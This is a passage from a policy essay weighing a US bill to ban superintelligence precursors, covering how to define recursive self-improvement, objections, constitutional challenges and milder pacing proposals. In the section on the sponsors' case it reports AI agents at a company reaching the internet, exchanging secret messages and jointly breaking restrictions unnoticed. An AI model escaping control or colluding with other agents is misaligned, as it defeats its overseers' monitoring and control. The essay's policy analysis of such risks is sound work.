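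A model could be illegal under the bill even if independent experts thought it fairly safe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic treats crossing that threshold as a reason to take more care, but under the bill a similar finding could be evidence of a crime.

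### Casar's narrower ban

The day after METR published its findings, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. In an interview released on November 11, he called for a "skinny bill" to stop RSI until people had better control of the technology. He described the bill as a priority for the new Congress, which meets in January 2027, and thought some Republicans might support it.

The broader bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3 unless both chambers pass it first. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass when it was introduced because Republicans controlled Congress. The skinny bill may therefore matter more. But when the interviewer asked Casar how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive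 self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

A definition is hard to write because AI already helps to build AI in ordinary ways. DeepSeek used worked solutions written by earlier versions of its models to train R1, and many developers use one model to grade another's answers. A broad definition of AI improving AI would cover both practices and so ban much of modern training. A narrow one that covered only research with no human involvement would be easy to avoid, because a company could have an employee approve each step.

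Legislators could instead define recursive self-improvement by its effect on the speed of progress. Anthropic's safety policy already contains a definition of this kind. As Cotra describes it, the company reaches a threshold of "dramatic acceleration" when its models are improving, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI and not from more compute or other inputs. Anthropic recently told investors that it might soon meet this threshold, and Cotra thinks METR's evidence shows that it already has.

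That is much clearer than "greatly accelerate", but it would be difficult to enforce. METR needed 11 weeks, private data and the company's cooperation to produce an estimate that ranges from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold. A company facing prison sentences would have good reason to choose the most favourable benchmarks. It could also argue for a faster historical baseline, which would make its current progress look less unusual. And officials could observe a doubling only after it had happened.

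Congress could also restrict the use of AI in AI research while leaving the models legal. For example, it could limit how much of a company's computing power AI agents may use for experiments on new models. The hospital could then keep its copy of Claude. Inspectors would have to separate AI research from other programming, which is difficult when the same employees write training software, customer products and safety tests. They would at least have records of computer use to examine, and if they made a mistake, the company would lose some research time but its customers would not lose a product.

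### The sponsors' case

Sanders and Casar argue that companies are losing control of systems they do not understand. Sanders's office describes an incident, made public in July, that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. More than 1,000 AI agents at the company found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and worked together to break its restrictions.

This is strong evidence that a leading company failed to monitor its own systems, and it supports binding rules on how companies run powerful models internally. It does not show that stopping development is the only remedy, since better isolation and faster detection might have prevented that incident. The sponsors answer that systems may escape such measures more easily as they improve, and that one failure could be irreversible.

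They also point out that companies promised to stop if this happened. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay releases if its models became too capable for its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta later made similar statements. Those promises let each company judge its own safeguards. Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

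Some people who build these systems support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Their support carries some weight because a ban could end their own jobs, but it does not show how likely the catastrophe is, and informed people disagree widely about that.

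### Objections and replies

Reason objects that the bill would punish companies for what their systems could do rather than for harm they have done. American law already restricts some dangerous materials because of the harm they could do. Since 2002, for example, laboratories have had to register with the federal government to keep certain pathogens, whether or not anyone has fallen ill. Waiting for harm before acting makes little sense if the first accident could kill millions.

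But the pathogen rules list the organisms they cover, and a laboratory can check that list. Deciding whether an AI system "could lead to" superintelligence requires a forecast, which may depend on several models that nobody has built yet. The objection is therefore strongest against the research precursor. Unlike a system that can break into a power grid, which is already dangerous, a system that speeds up research is dangerous only if its successors are dangerous and nobody stops them.

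Reason also criticises the bill for making reckless violations a crime as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it without good reason. The bill's sponsors have said publicly that current models have banned traits, so a developer could hardly claim not to know of the risk. Managers of an ordinary training run might therefore face prosecution even if they had hoped to avoid every precursor.

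There is still a good reason to include recklessness, because if only intentional violations were crimes, a company could protect itself by not testing its models for dangerous abilities. Congress could reduce the unfairness and keep the pressure on companies to test by protecting developers who test thoroughly, report a precursor promptly and stop using the model. Sanders and Casar don't mention such a protection in their summary.

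The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that the bill would sacrifice the benefits of more capable AI, which could speed up medical and scientific discoveries, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Casar replied to similar concerns by saying that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. His reply would be more convincing if the bill defined the precursors more narrowly. A specialised system like AlphaFold would probably stay legal, but the bill might take away the general models that many scientists also use.

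Foreign competition makes the drawbacks of a long pause harder to judge, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The bill would direct the government to seek an international ban and use export controls, but it would take effect whether or not other countries agreed. President Donald Trump opposes international control of AI and told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". A pause without China might still reduce the danger if American companies are well ahead and sell or leak their advances to others, but it would help less as rivals caught up.

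Even some campaigners for stricter AI rules have not fully backed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

### Constitutional limits

Developers would probably challenge the law on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. Earlier challenges to American encryption rules offer a partial precedent. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that a mathematician's encryption code was speech and that the government could not require a licence to publish it abroad. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the decision never became binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said the government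 may regulate what code does more easily than what it expresses.

AI models are further from ordinary speech than source code is. Programmers read code to learn from it, but nobody can read billions of parameters that way. Models also produce text, and courts have not settled whether that text is protected speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

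The result may depend on how Congress words the rule. Judges are usually more lenient towards a law that regulates conduct and restricts speech only as a side effect. Limits on chips, training runs or automated experiments fit that description fairly well. A ban on systems that can "deceive" people or explain how to build weapons is closer to regulating speech by its content, which a court would examine more strictly. The government could still win, because judges often defer to it on national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban even expert advice to terrorist groups.

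Requiring approval before release raises a further constitutional problem if a court treats a model, or its release, as speech. The Supreme Court is especially suspicious of laws that make speakers ask permission first, and has required such schemes to have clear standards, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. An approval requirement would be more likely to survive a challenge if the department had to apply published tests within a fixed time than if it had an open-ended power to refuse.

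Congress can regulate dangerous experiments, but it has much less power to stop scientists from publishing their results. In 1979 a federal judge blocked *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. This limit on restricting publication would directly affect the draft treaty's ban on publishing AI research. It would affect the Sanders-Casar bill less, as long as officials did not treat a paper about a better algorithm as part of "developing" a banned system.

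The vague wording creates a separate problem, because the Constitution requires criminal laws to give people fair notice of what is illegal. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that increased sentences for crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. Jurors would have to guess even more to decide whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence. The fixed list of precursors helps if prosecutors cannot add to it, but "greatly accelerate" would still need a definition.

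Owners might also demand compensation if the government destroyed a model worth billions of dollars, but their case would be weaker than it first appears. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court allowed a state to ban brewing without compensating brewers whose buildings lost most of their value, because a state may prohibit uses of property that it considers harmful. Ordering the destruction of property is a more serious intrusion than restricting its use, but courts have often excused governments from paying when they destroy property to prevent an immediate danger.

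### Pacing research without banning it

A less drastic proposal would slow automated research only if it became too dangerous. It followed an open letter in which AI company employees asked governments to "pace" the development of leading models. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, propose that officials decide in advance at what point automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move researchers and computing power from the riskiest projects to safety research, defences against AI-driven harm, or spreading the benefits of existing models.

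This policy is also non-neutral, since officials would identify "preferred capability research pathways that pose less risk". But companies would keep their models, and the government would redirect research without criminalizing it. Fist and Khan are not sure that even this would do more good than harm, so they recommend preparations that would cost little or still be useful if the danger never appeared. The Sanders-Casar bill clearly meets neither condition.

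The first preparations concern information. Fist and Khan want Congress to require companies to report incidents and explain how they manage the risks of automated research. They would also give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and place some of its staff inside the leading companies. One bill they describe, the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, would require reports on internal models that can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. That wording is about as vague as the Sanders-Casar precursor, but misreading it would result in an unnecessary or missing report rather than a prison sentence.

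Moving resources to safety work might slow research less than supporters expect. Under Cotra's assumption that labour and experiment compute matter equally, a company that moved half of its experiment compute to safety work would slow its algorithmic progress by about 29%. If AI then doubled the productivity of the remaining research, the company would return to its original speed. To pace development, the government would therefore have to limit the use of AI for research as well as compute, or keep increasing the share that companies moved.

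Officials would also have to check that companies had changed their priorities. A tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning can make the model both safer and more capable, so a company could describe much of its usual research as safety work. Verification is even harder between countries. Fist and Khan report that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technology for checking how AI chips are used, and that none of this technology is mature. They warn that without better methods, a complete pause may be the only kind of pacing governments can verify.
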